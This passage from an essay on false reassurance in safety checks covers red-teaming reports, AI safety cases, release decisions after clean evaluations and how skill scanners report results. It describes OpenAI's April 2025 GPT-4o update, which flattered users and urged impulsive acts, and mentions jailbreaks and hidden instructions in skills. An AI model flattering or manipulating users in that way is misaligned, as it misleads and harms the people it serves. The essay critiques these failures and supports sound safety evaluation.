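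Leape's explanation is plausible, but people could use it to dismiss any disappointing result. To test it, researchers would have to watch operations and check whether patients do better where teams follow the list properly. The first study had no comparison group, so other improvements may have contributed to its results, and staff may have taken more care because they knew researchers were collecting data.

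Neither study measured whether the checklist made surgeons less careful about anything that was not on it. Such an effect could have hidden some benefit in Ontario, but staff ticking boxes without doing the checks would explain the result equally well. Similarly, a company that requires a reviewer to tick "skill reviewed" cannot tell from a 100% completion rate whether the reviewer read the skills carefully or not at all.

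### When more guards mean less security

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards to a nuclear site can make it less secure. Guards can share a weakness, such as the same poor training, whereas the usual case for adding more assumes that they fail independently. Any of them might also help a thief.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of an attack from outside, and each guard has a 50% chance of stopping it. Each guard also has a 1% chance of being an accomplice who can let thieves in no matter what the other guards do.

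| Guards | An outside attack succeeds | At least one guard is an accomplice | Either happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 6% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 3% | 4.2% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 9.6% | 9.6% |

Three guards are the best number in this example, and ten are worse than one. A security tool that can read all of a company's files and passwords creates a similar danger, because an attacker who takes over the tool gains the same access. A fifth scanner may catch a few more malicious skills, but it also gives attackers another program to target.

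Sagan's second concern was shirking, in which each guard does less because others are also on duty. The Nimrod organisations relied on one another's work in much the same way, and so did the teams of AI agents that left nobody to test the finished program. Sagan also warned of overcompensation, in which managers feel protected by the extra guards and run the site more dangerously. This is risk compensation by an organisation, and the people who take the extra risk may never meet the guards.

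Sagan showed how extra protection can backfire but did not measure how often it does. Another layer can still help, as the scanner did in the earlier example, when the team kept its attentive reviewer and its isolation.

### Security theatre

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government stationed National Guard troops at airports. Schneier uses them as an example of security theatre because their guns had no bullets. The troops might have deterred someone who did not know this, but they mainly affected how passengers felt. Schneier argues that security is both a fact and a feeling, and that people can feel safe when they are in danger or afraid when they are safe.

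In the second case, theatre can be useful. Schneier's *In Praise of Security Theater* (2007) discusses electronic bracelets that set off an alarm if someone takes a newborn out of a maternity ward. Schneier put the chance of such an abduction in the United States at about one in 375,000, so the bracelets could prevent very little harm. But they were cheap and calmed parents whose fear was out of proportion to the risk. After someone poisoned bottles of the painkiller Tylenol in 1982, tamper-resistant packaging helped people feel safe enough to buy medicine again, even though a determined poisoner could still get round it.

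By this standard, a scanner that detects very little could still do some good if its badge persuaded an overly fearful company to use harmless skills, but the same badge would do harm at a company that already installed skills without reading them. The badge's designer usually can't tell which kind of company will see it. An accurate account of the risk could reassure the first company without misleading the second, though it might reassure people more slowly than a green tick.

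The bracelets were also unlikely to make parents careless, since parents wouldn't leave a newborn unattended because of one. But a team with a clean scan can benefit from relaxing, so reassurance that would be harmless in a maternity ward may lead the company to lose a working safeguard.

### Red-teaming as a public assurance

Companies can also cite red-teaming as proof that a model is safe, even when the red team found problems. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises, including tests of GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude, and surveyed 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what red-teaming is for, who should do it or what a report should contain.

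The exercises called red-teaming involved very different amounts of work. According to two reports, red-teaming went on for six or seven months before release, while crowdsourced testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Testers with little time tended to return to areas where harmful answers were easy to get, and might never test for risks that took longer to explore.

Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour. One led to the release of a full set of 38,961 attacks. Companies had reasons to withhold details, since examples can help attackers, but readers often could not tell which risks the team had covered or whether the developer had fixed the problems the team found. Feffer and colleagues recommended that reports at least name the important risks that the team knowingly left untested.

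Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red-teaming as an answer to every safety concern "verges on security theater". This criticism applies more to the public claims than to the testing. In all six exercises, red-teaming found harmful behaviour, including problems that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. It therefore improved security, at least where developers fixed the problems. The study also relied on what companies chose to publish, so their private work may have been more orderly than it looked.

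More companies now explain their red-teaming methods, but a reader still cannot assume that two red-team reports cover the same ground. A 2023 US presidential order mentioned red-teaming eight times but left open who should test and for what, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. That month, Microsoft published *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which describes how its teams define the threats they test for and draws on far more exercises than Feffer and colleagues could find. It still acknowledges many open questions about how to run red-teaming and "a healthy dose of skepticism" about how well it works. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) found that most efforts still focused narrowly on technical flaws in models.

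### Safety cases for AI models

AI developers have also adopted safety cases, which Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include in their safety frameworks. Feakins and colleagues fear that AI safety cases could become "paper safety", the term Haddon-Cave used for the Nimrod regime. They argue that much of the AI research treats a model as safe because its developer cannot find problems with it at release. Aircraft engineers base their safety argument on decisions made throughout design and manufacture, with tests as only one part. The equivalent for an AI model would include a record of how the developer changed the model's training to limit dangerous knowledge.

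They accept that researchers working on AI safety cases use rigorous tests and do not intend to write rubber-stamp documents. The comparison with aircraft is also limited, because engineers can usually calculate how a thicker part will affect a wing's strength, whereas AI developers often cannot predict what a change in training will do. Because they have less other evidence, AI developers may have to rely more on tests, which is a reason to be less confident in the finished argument.

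Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects to safety cases for AI because he thinks they make people reason worse, and he would rather developers concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. The disagreement is partly about whether companies under commercial pressure would write the proper kind. There is also no agreed way to measure how convincing a safety case is. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reports significant doubt among practitioners that anyone can attach a reliable probability to a safety case's conclusion.

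One proposal is to have reviewers read a risk case, which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence rejected risk cases, and that the people who invented risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Neither point shows that using both would fail for AI. Someone assigned to argue that the Nimrod was dangerous would not have started from the belief that it was "safe anyway", and would have had a good reason to read the entry on H73.

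### What state laws ask of developers and auditors

California's SB 53 has required large AI developers since January 2026 to publish safety frameworks explaining how they intend to assess and limit severe risks. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026).

Neither law requires an independent audit, so neither makes an auditor state what the audit covered. California does require large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model, and to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer could meet the second requirement by saying in one sentence that an outside group tested the model, without saying which attacks the group did not have time to try.

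Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Independence alone will not make these audits informative, since QinetiQ was also an independent adviser. If an auditor checks only whether a company followed its own framework, the company can pass even if the framework omits a serious danger. To judge a clean audit, a reader would need to know which models and risks the auditor examined, and whether the auditor repeated any tests or only read the company's account of them. The reader would also need the audit's date, because a developer may release several new models before the next one.

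## Release decisions at AI companies after clean evaluations

A company that develops an AI model faces much the same decision as the team with the scanned skill, but it decides on behalf of millions of users. It tests the model, then decides whether to release it and with which safeguards. The largest developers have published rules for this, so a company that adds only light safeguards after a clean evaluation may be following its own policy. Whether light safeguards are reasonable depends on what the evaluation could have revealed.

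### How test results determine the safeguards

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not provide those safeguards in time. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

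Under a rule of this kind, a company must add safeguards if a model reaches a certain capability, and may do without them if the model falls short. The 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the lighter of two standards for models "sufficiently far away from the existing Capability Thresholds". A clean evaluation therefore permits lighter protection by design. This has benefits, because safeguards also get in the way of harmless work. When Anthropic released *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it warned that Fable's filters would sometimes catch harmless requests, although they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

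The words "sufficiently far away" require the company to show that a model is weak enough for light protection. If the tests leave this unclear, the stricter standard applies. Under the opposite rule, a company would add safeguards only after a test had demonstrated danger. An uninformative test would then be enough to avoid them, which would give the company a reason to test less thoroughly.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use a known type of weapon. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new type. For CB-1, Anthropic plans to filter conversations, control access and protect the model against theft. For CB-2, it would apply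 protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses and advise governments on the most worrying threats. Other thresholds cover sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research.

Anthropic's policy does not specify which test scores would put a model over a threshold. The company writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations it will use to decide this, and it relies on broader arguments about risk. It also recommends the most demanding safeguards for the whole industry but does not promise to follow them alone. Both changes leave more to the company's judgement than a fixed rule would.

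Earlier results can also reduce testing. Anthropic may skip uplift trials, which measure how much better people do a task with a model's help, for models that do not push the frontier. This saves effort if a new model is weaker in every relevant way than one the company has already tested. But if the company underestimated the stronger model, it may repeat the mistake with weaker ones if it skips the trials for them.

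### Ruled out, not ruled out and no evidence found

A company can describe a reassuring result in ways that sound alike but mean very different things. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports on the tests before release, contains several examples. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users.

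| Type of claim | Anthropic's wording | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| Ruled out | Mythos 5.1 "does not cross the CB-2 threshold" | Did not classify it as CB-2, but kept extra biology safeguards |
| Not ruled out | "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes CB-1 | Treated it as having CB-1 capabilities and applied the matching protections |
| No evidence found | "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1 | Kept a wide safety margin in its cybersecurity filters |

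"Does not cross" is false if the model has the ability in question, but "not found evidence" remains true even if there is a critical jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) that nobody has found yet. Like a clean scan, "not found evidence" comes close to ruling out a problem only if the search would probably have found it.

The company can also decide that a test is uninformative. In an evaluation of influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because models had apparently reached the limit of what the test could measure and the people they tried to influence were simulated. Those are fair objections, but a company that raised such objections only to bad results would make its models look safer than they are. Anthropic has also questioned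 a test with a more reassuring result. In a test of designing DNA that evades safety screening, Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten pathogens, and Anthropic plans to retire the test because it doubts that the scores mean much.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please users. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put the number of people using ChatGPT at 500 million a week.

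OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI came to release the update. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the experienced staff who had spent time talking to the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

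OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test in its release process measured it. The evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI therefore had to decide whether a few testers' unease was enough reason to hold back an update with good results. It released the update because users had responded well, and later admitted that "this was the wrong call".

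The good results should have done little to settle the testers' concern. Suppose 10% of updates are badly sycophantic, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of those and 20% of the others. Their unease raises the probability of sycophancy from 10% to 25%. An evaluation that does not measure sycophancy is equally likely to look good either way, so a good result leaves the probability at 25%. If users approve of 80% of sycophantic updates and only 60% of the others, because people like flattery, a good A/B test result then raises the probability to 31%.

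Another reason the A/B test was a poor check is that it measured, among other things, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had also added to the model's training. OpenAI believes that adding them probably contributed to the problem, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The same preference could have skewed the test results.

OpenAI's decision to release the update was mainly an error in weighing evidence, and a clear case of false reassurance. Its expert testers were a working safeguard, and it overruled them because other checks found nothing wrong. There is no sign that OpenAI chose a riskier update because it had good tests, or that it removed a safeguard beforehand, as risk compensation would involve. The decision does resemble risk compensation in that OpenAI might have listened to the testers if it had had no favourable results to set against their unease,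 but nobody outside the company can check that. It is also hard to judge how strong a warning the testers gave, because OpenAI did not say how often they had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well.

Monitoring after release limited the damage. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

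OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B tests look good and the only evidence of a problem is indirect or comes from testers' impressions. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and publish known limitations with each update. The sycophancy tests cover the problem OpenAI missed. Giving more weight to testers could also help with problems nobody has written a test for, although it will probably delay some harmless updates.

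### Biology and Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, after judging that the model did not cross CB-2. The judgement about the previous version, Mythos 5.1, shows how much such a conclusion can depend on human opinion. Its automated tests relevant to CB-2 were not clean. Mythos 5.1 beat at least three-quarters of 57 skilled human participants on an RNA sequence design task. It also passed Anthropic's benchmark for predicting whether altered virus shells would assemble.

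Anthropic considers such tests necessary but not sufficient for judging the risk, and gave more weight to what experts saw when they tried to plan attacks with the model. The biologists gave the model's help a median score of 2 out of 4, where 4 means insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Experts reported that the model offered few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only a specialist would catch.

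These are good reasons to doubt that the model could replace a leading scientist, but they come from small panels that did not always agree. The participants also generally used an earlier version without safeguards, and Anthropic suspects that version's weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced. Anthropic says this modestly reduces its confidence. If that suspicion is right, the exercise made the released model look less capable than it was.

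In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the new model had not crossed CB-2. In the exercises Mowshowitz quotes from Anthropic's report, no plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the work without Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5, another Claude model. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said that without Mythos 5.2 they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed.

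Mowshowitz wanted Anthropic to explain what numbers would have put the model over the threshold. Without those numbers, each version can be a little better than the last and still be judged below the threshold. Mowshowitz expects that a model will eventually bring a sudden change, and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

Steady progress on individual steps can sharply raise a model's success rate on a whole project. Suppose a project has ten steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right half the time completes the project about once in 1,000 attempts. At 80% per step it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time. Evaluators who saw the model fail nearly every time at 50% would have little warning of what a few more improvements could do. Someone might also find a better way to use a model after its release,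 when the company has no new version to test.

Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had reached the wrong conclusion on another threshold. Under Anthropic's policy, AI research counts as dramatically accelerated if automation has plausibly doubled the rate of AI progress. Mowshowitz cites METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. That range does not rule out a doubling. But METR and Anthropic may be measuring different things, and Anthropic notes in its policy that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

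### What a trial with 153 novices leaves possible

Unlike expert opinion, a randomised trial can show whether access to a model changes what people achieve. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025 without the usual safety filters, while the others could use only the internet.

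Four of the 77 novices with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, but the estimate was imprecise. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from the models cutting novices' chance of success by three-quarters to multiplying it by more than two and a half.

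The trial was imprecise because very few participants finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them, a ratio of 2.1. That ratio lies inside the interval, so the trial could not exclude the relative effect it was designed to detect. The researchers calculated that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

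A null result from such a trial should change beliefs only slightly. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the models double the odds of success and that they have no effect. If the trial has a 64% chance of missing a real doubling and a 95% chance of finding nothing when there is no effect, then by Bayes' rule a null result lowers the probability of a doubling from 50% to 40%.

Other results from the trial suggested a modest benefit from language models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. People with language models also progressed further at 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers combined all the tasks and estimated that the models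 multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The null result does make very large effects unlikely. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions at a computer, and access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. That is about a fourfold increase in the odds of a correct answer. If the models had helped as much in the laboratory, about 23% of their users would have completed the core tasks, instead of the 5.2% who did. An effect of that size is outside the trial's interval.

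A company could therefore cite the computer tasks as a sign of danger or the laboratory trial as a sign of safety, and its numbers would be accurate either way. The trial is closer to what an attacker would have to do, but it tested models from 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst that leading models could do, especially with better tools or more skilled users.

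### Protections without proof of danger

Anthropic has repeatedly kept or added safeguards when tests left the danger uncertain. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its stricter ASL-3 protections as a precaution. Anthropic (2026) introduced version 3.0 of its policy in February and described biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models had arrived by the time the results were ready.

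Anthropic concluded that neither Mythos 5 nor Mythos 5.1 crossed the CB-2 threshold, but still used broader biology safeguards for them than for weaker models. These safeguards resemble the ones its policy would require above the threshold, so if that conclusion is wrong, the error would do less damage than if the company had removed them. Anthropic also says it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold when the matching protections are already in place.

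The trial with novices could lead to opposite release decisions, depending on where a company places the burden of proof. If the company adds safeguards only when a trial demonstrates that a model helps attackers, the difference between 5.2% and 6.6% would let it release the model without them. A company that drops safeguards only when a trial rules out a doubling of success would keep them, because the upper limit of 2.62 is above 2.

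These cases are evidence against the idea that companies drop safeguards whenever a test gives them an excuse. However, they come from one company's account of its own decisions, and companies have more reason to publicise caution than carelessness. The pressure to relax safeguards will also probably grow as filters block more legitimate research.

### When safety work leads a developer to take more risk

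Safeguards can also make it possible to release a more powerful model. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it wrote that it had added safeguards because people could otherwise misuse the model to cause serious damage. The release may still have been safer than releasing a weaker model with no filters. The economist Philip Trammell has built a simple mathematical model of when safety work leaves the world less safe.

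In Trammell's model, people outside an AI lab first do an amount of safety work, S. The lab then chooses how capable a system to release, C. It does no safety work of its own, so the model leaves out the possibility that outside work merely replaces the lab's. More capability raises the chance of a catastrophe, and more safety work lowers it:

probability of avoiding catastrophe = e^(−C/S)

The lab values a catastrophe at 0 and any other outcome at C + k, where C is the AI's capability and k is the value the lab places on a world without the new AI. It chooses C to maximize (C + k) × e^(−C/S), where S is the amount of safety work. Setting the derivative to zero gives C = S − k, or no release if S is smaller than k. Once S exceeds k, each extra unit of safety work leads the lab to add one unit of capability.

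If k is zero, the probability of avoiding catastrophe is 1/e, or 37%, however much safety work people do, because the lab takes enough extra risk to cancel the benefit. If k is positive, meaning the lab prefers a world without AI to a catastrophe, more safety work makes a catastrophe more likely once S exceeds k. Safety work raises the chance of survival only if k is negative, meaning the lab considers life without AI worse than a catastrophe.

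This result depends on the lab always gaining from more capability. In reality, the gains may stop at some point. The table shows both cases for k = 1. In the last two columns, the lab gains nothing from capability above 3.

| Safety work | Capability, no limit | Catastrophe avoided | Capability, limit of 3 | Catastrophe avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
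| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 3 | 69% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 3 | 90% |

When there is a limit, safety work at first increases the danger, because it makes release worthwhile. Once the lab reaches the limit, further safety work reduces the danger. Trammell compares this to aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and fewer planes would crash in total. Once flying was common, further improvements made each flight much safer, and passengers had little to gain from reckless flying.

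The percentages come from a convenient formula and are not forecasts. Trammell thinks compensation is probably only partial in most cases, because benefits have limits and developers take time to respond. But in the model, even a well-informed lab acting in its own interest can add more risk than the safety work removes. In the table, the lab prefers every increase in safety work, even though the chance of catastrophe rises.

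A clean evaluation, unlike safety work, changes only how safe the lab thinks the system is. In the row with two units of safety work, a lab that reads too much into a clean result and believes there are four would release a system with a capability of 3 instead of 1. It would expect a 47% chance of avoiding catastrophe, but the true chance would be 22%, compared with 61% if it had judged correctly. An evaluation that revealed a danger could have the opposite effect, and Trammell suggests using evaluations to correct a lab that underestimates the risk.

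One critic commented that the model applies only if concern about safety is holding labs back. If they are already developing AI as fast as they can, they have no restraint to give up, and safety work simply helps. Trammell agreed that labs were not showing much restraint at the time, but thought this could change. By 2026, Anthropic was showing some. It blocked certain uses of biology and cybersecurity in Fable and limited Mythos to vetted users, restrictions it could loosen in response to a clean evaluation.

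The same critic argued that much safety research helps developers agree on how large the risks are, which could prevent the most optimistic lab from proceeding alone. The model leaves out this benefit because it has only one lab. The critic also pointed out that some useful AI poses no risk of catastrophe, while the formula assigns some risk to any capability above zero. Trammell replied that zero can represent the most capable system that carries no such risk.

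Another reader doubted that labs and outside safety researchers want very different things, and thought they disagree mainly about how large the risk is. Trammell expected their preferences to differ too, but accepted that differences in belief could matter more. He also agreed with a further comment that when people greatly overestimate how much a safety project has reduced the risk, someone should correct them, because otherwise the project may do more harm than good.

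## How tools should report what they did and did not check

Better wording could stop people from reading too much into a clean result. Experiments with breast scans suggest that wording can change how many problems people miss. However, the general warning that many AI safety scanners put next to a reassuring verdict may do little.

### An alert only, or also an all-clear

*The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) reports a test of four wordings for a computer aid that looks for breast cancer. The participants had no medical training and took part for course credit. After learning to recognise cancers, each person judged 300 scans, including 30 to which the researchers had added a cancer. The aid's verdict appeared as a message beside the scan.

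| Experiment | Participants | Message if the aid suspected cancer | Message otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | "Cancer Present" | none |
| 2 | 39 | "Cancer Likely" | none |
| 3 | 38 | "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" |
| 4 | 36 | "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" |

The aid was equally accurate in all four experiments. It raised an alert for 20 of the 30 cancers and for 90 of the 270 healthy scans. Of the 190 scans without an alert, 10 (about 5%) contained a cancer, whether or not the aid showed an all-clear message.

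People missed more cancers when every scan came with either an alert or an all-clear than when only alerts appeared (p = 0.007). In particular, they missed more of the cancers that the aid had failed to flag. The all-clear gave them no new information, because the aid had examined every scan in all four experiments. But people were less willing to report a cancer when they saw an all-clear than when there was no message.

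A definite alert with no all-clear, the wording used in the first experiment, led to the fewest misses overall. Misses differed significantly between the four wordings (p = 0.02), but wording explained only about 6% of the variation between participants. False alarms did not differ significantly, so leaving out the all-clear had no obvious downside.

It is less clear that alerts should sound definite. Using "present" rather than "likely" had no significant overall effect on misses (p = 0.19). In the second experiment, people missed more cancers with a "Cancer Likely" alert than with no alert, which Patterson and Kunar could not explain, but this did not happen in the fourth experiment.

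The researchers compared separate experiments that they had not preregistered. Every group had the aid, so the results can't show whether people would have missed fewer cancers without it. Cancer was also much more common in the experiments than in real screening.

By analogy, a scanner should not label a skill "safe" when it finds nothing. But if it displayed nothing, a scanned skill would look like an unscanned one, as with the unstamped headlines described earlier. "TRUE" stamps solved that problem for headlines, but those stamps were always correct, whereas "Cancer Absent" appeared on every cancer the aid missed. A scanner might avoid both problems by listing what it examined without giving a verdict on the whole skill.

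### Warnings that the tool can be wrong

Warning people that an aid makes mistakes has had mixed results. Patterson and Kunar built on earlier experiments in which red boxes marked suspicious areas of a scan. A mild warning that the boxes could cause people to miss cancers had no detectable effect. A stronger warning, that the boxes were often wrong and people should ignore them, reduced misses when a box was in the wrong place, but only in an experiment where half of the scans contained a cancer. When 10% did, it reduced false alarms but not misses.

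The low-prevalence result is more relevant to scanners because most skills are harmless. But each group had only about 20 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The researchers also told the comparison group to use the boxes, so it is unclear how the warning would compare with neutral instructions.

The timing of a tool's results may matter more than a warning. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) found that people missed fewer cancers, with no more false alarms, when they searched each scan before seeing the computer's marks. When people could choose whether to see the marks, few did. Users may be just as unlikely to open a separate page about an AI safety tool's limitations.

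*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested general warnings on 2,610 people. Each person discussed a real conflict from their life with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. One group saw no warning. The others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The banner said that the chatbot was AI, that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, or that it might do so and that this harmed relationships and well-being.

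The table shows how each banner changed people's answers compared with no banner, in standard deviations.

| Measure | "AI" notice | Warning about flattery | Warning about flattery and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | less than 0.08 either way | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | less than 0.08 either way | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
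| Intention to repair the conflict | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The two explicit warnings slightly reduced trust, but no banner had a statistically significant effect on the last two measures. Ibrahim and colleagues concluded that warnings change how people see a flattering AI without reliably reducing its influence, and may therefore give "a false sense of protection".

The contrast between opinion and influence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The explicit warnings reduced people's belief that they were in the right by nearly as much as they reduced trust in the chatbot's performance. Before the study, the researchers set 0.15 as the smallest effect that would matter. For both explicit warnings, the confidence interval for the effect on belief in being right extended to about 0.2, so an effect large enough to matter remains possible. The clearest null result is that the strongest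 warning did not make people much more willing to repair the conflict, since the upper limit of that confidence interval was only 0.09.

The results may not apply to scan reports, because scan reports don't flatter the reader. But they resemble the case of the programmers who knew that their automatic checks covered only basic functions and were still confident in defective code. A user could likewise agree that scanners miss things and install the skill anyway.

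One explanation from Ibrahim and colleagues is that general warnings do not feel personally relevant. If so, users might pay more attention to "one file in this skill was unreadable" than to "no scanner is perfect". Nobody appears to have tested this with scan reports.

### What scanners show their users

Only some users of Cisco's scanner see the company's warning that no findings does not mean no risk. In the sample output published with version 2.0.11, a clean scan has the status "No findings", followed by a note that this is no guarantee. The sample output in Cisco's *Quick Start* has "Status: [OK] SAFE", with no note.

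The scanner's "is_safe" field is an even weaker assurance, because it means only that there were no high or critical findings, as Cisco explains in its sample code. A skill with four medium-severity findings would therefore count as safe. The sample code prints the number of findings and the highest severity, but Cisco tells the developer to review the findings only if "is_safe" is false. Cisco's automatic GitHub Actions check also fails by default only for high or critical findings.

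Other companies use reassuring verdicts. In Palo Alto Networks' *Review Skill Scan Results*, a skill that passes all the blocking rules is "Allowed" and "recommended for use" under the customer's current settings. A customer with lax settings could get this recommendation for a skill that stricter settings would block.

A written warning has no effect when a program makes the decision. Cisco's DefenseClaw, a system for enforcing security rules, passes the verdict from Cisco's scanner directly to an automatic admission rule. CNOE's *Skill scanner pipeline* (2026), a specification for adding the same scanner to another platform, requires a disclaimer wherever the product names the scanner. The disclaimer may help people who read it, but an automatic rule needs the limitations as data. For example, if the output included a count of unreadable files, the rule could hold back any skill with at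 least one.

Some tools already record part of this information. Semgrep's *JSON and SARIF* lists a field for skipped rules in the output of its code scanner. ClawHub's *ClawScan security* (2026) gives the date of a scan, the version of the skill and the language model that reviewed it. It also advises users to check any outside tools the skill recommends. But a user could easily stop reading at the verdict, which is "Benign" with "high" confidence.

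A failed scan can also look like a clean one. HOL's *Report formats and CI* describes a tool that continues the scan when Cisco's analysis is unavailable and notes this in a subsection of the report. According to GitLab's *Security scanner integration*, a failed scanning job does not stop the automated process by default. This keeps a broken scanner from holding up everyone's work, but someone who sees only that the process finished may assume that the scan did too.

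Settings also affect what "no findings" means. Cisco's scanner gives each skill an analysability score, which falls if the skill contains programs or other files that the scanner can't interpret. *Custom policy configuration*, a guide to the scanner's settings, shows that a score of 85% counts as low risk under the permissive policy but medium risk under the balanced and strict ones. The permissive policy also turns off eight rules that the other two use.

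Users can also have a language model analyse a skill several times and keep only the findings that most runs agree on. Cisco recommends this to reduce false alarms, but it can also discard findings of attacks that most runs miss. Suppose each run has a 20% chance of detecting a hidden instruction, and the runs are independent. With three runs, at least one would detect the instruction 49% of the time, but a majority would detect it only 10% of the time. The report should therefore state whether this setting was used, because it can greatly change what the scan finds.

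### Reporting standards for AI evaluations

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether an AI model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The standard has 28 criteria, developed in consultation with 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies, and comes with a three-page template for developers. The criteria measure how well a developer describes a test, so a poor test described thoroughly could still score well. Version 1 covers only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and no later version appears to have been published.

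Several of STREAM's criteria would help a reader judge a reassuring result. Developers should state what score would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and what evidence would have changed their overall conclusion. They should also disclose which safeguards were active during the test, because a model can get a low score by refusing questions it could otherwise answer. A low score may also mean the testers did not try hard enough to bring out the model's abilities, so STREAM asks for details of their methods.

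*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025. OpenAI's report on its o3 model at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19. None of the reports gave an example question, a full account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or concrete conditions that would have overturned the conclusion.

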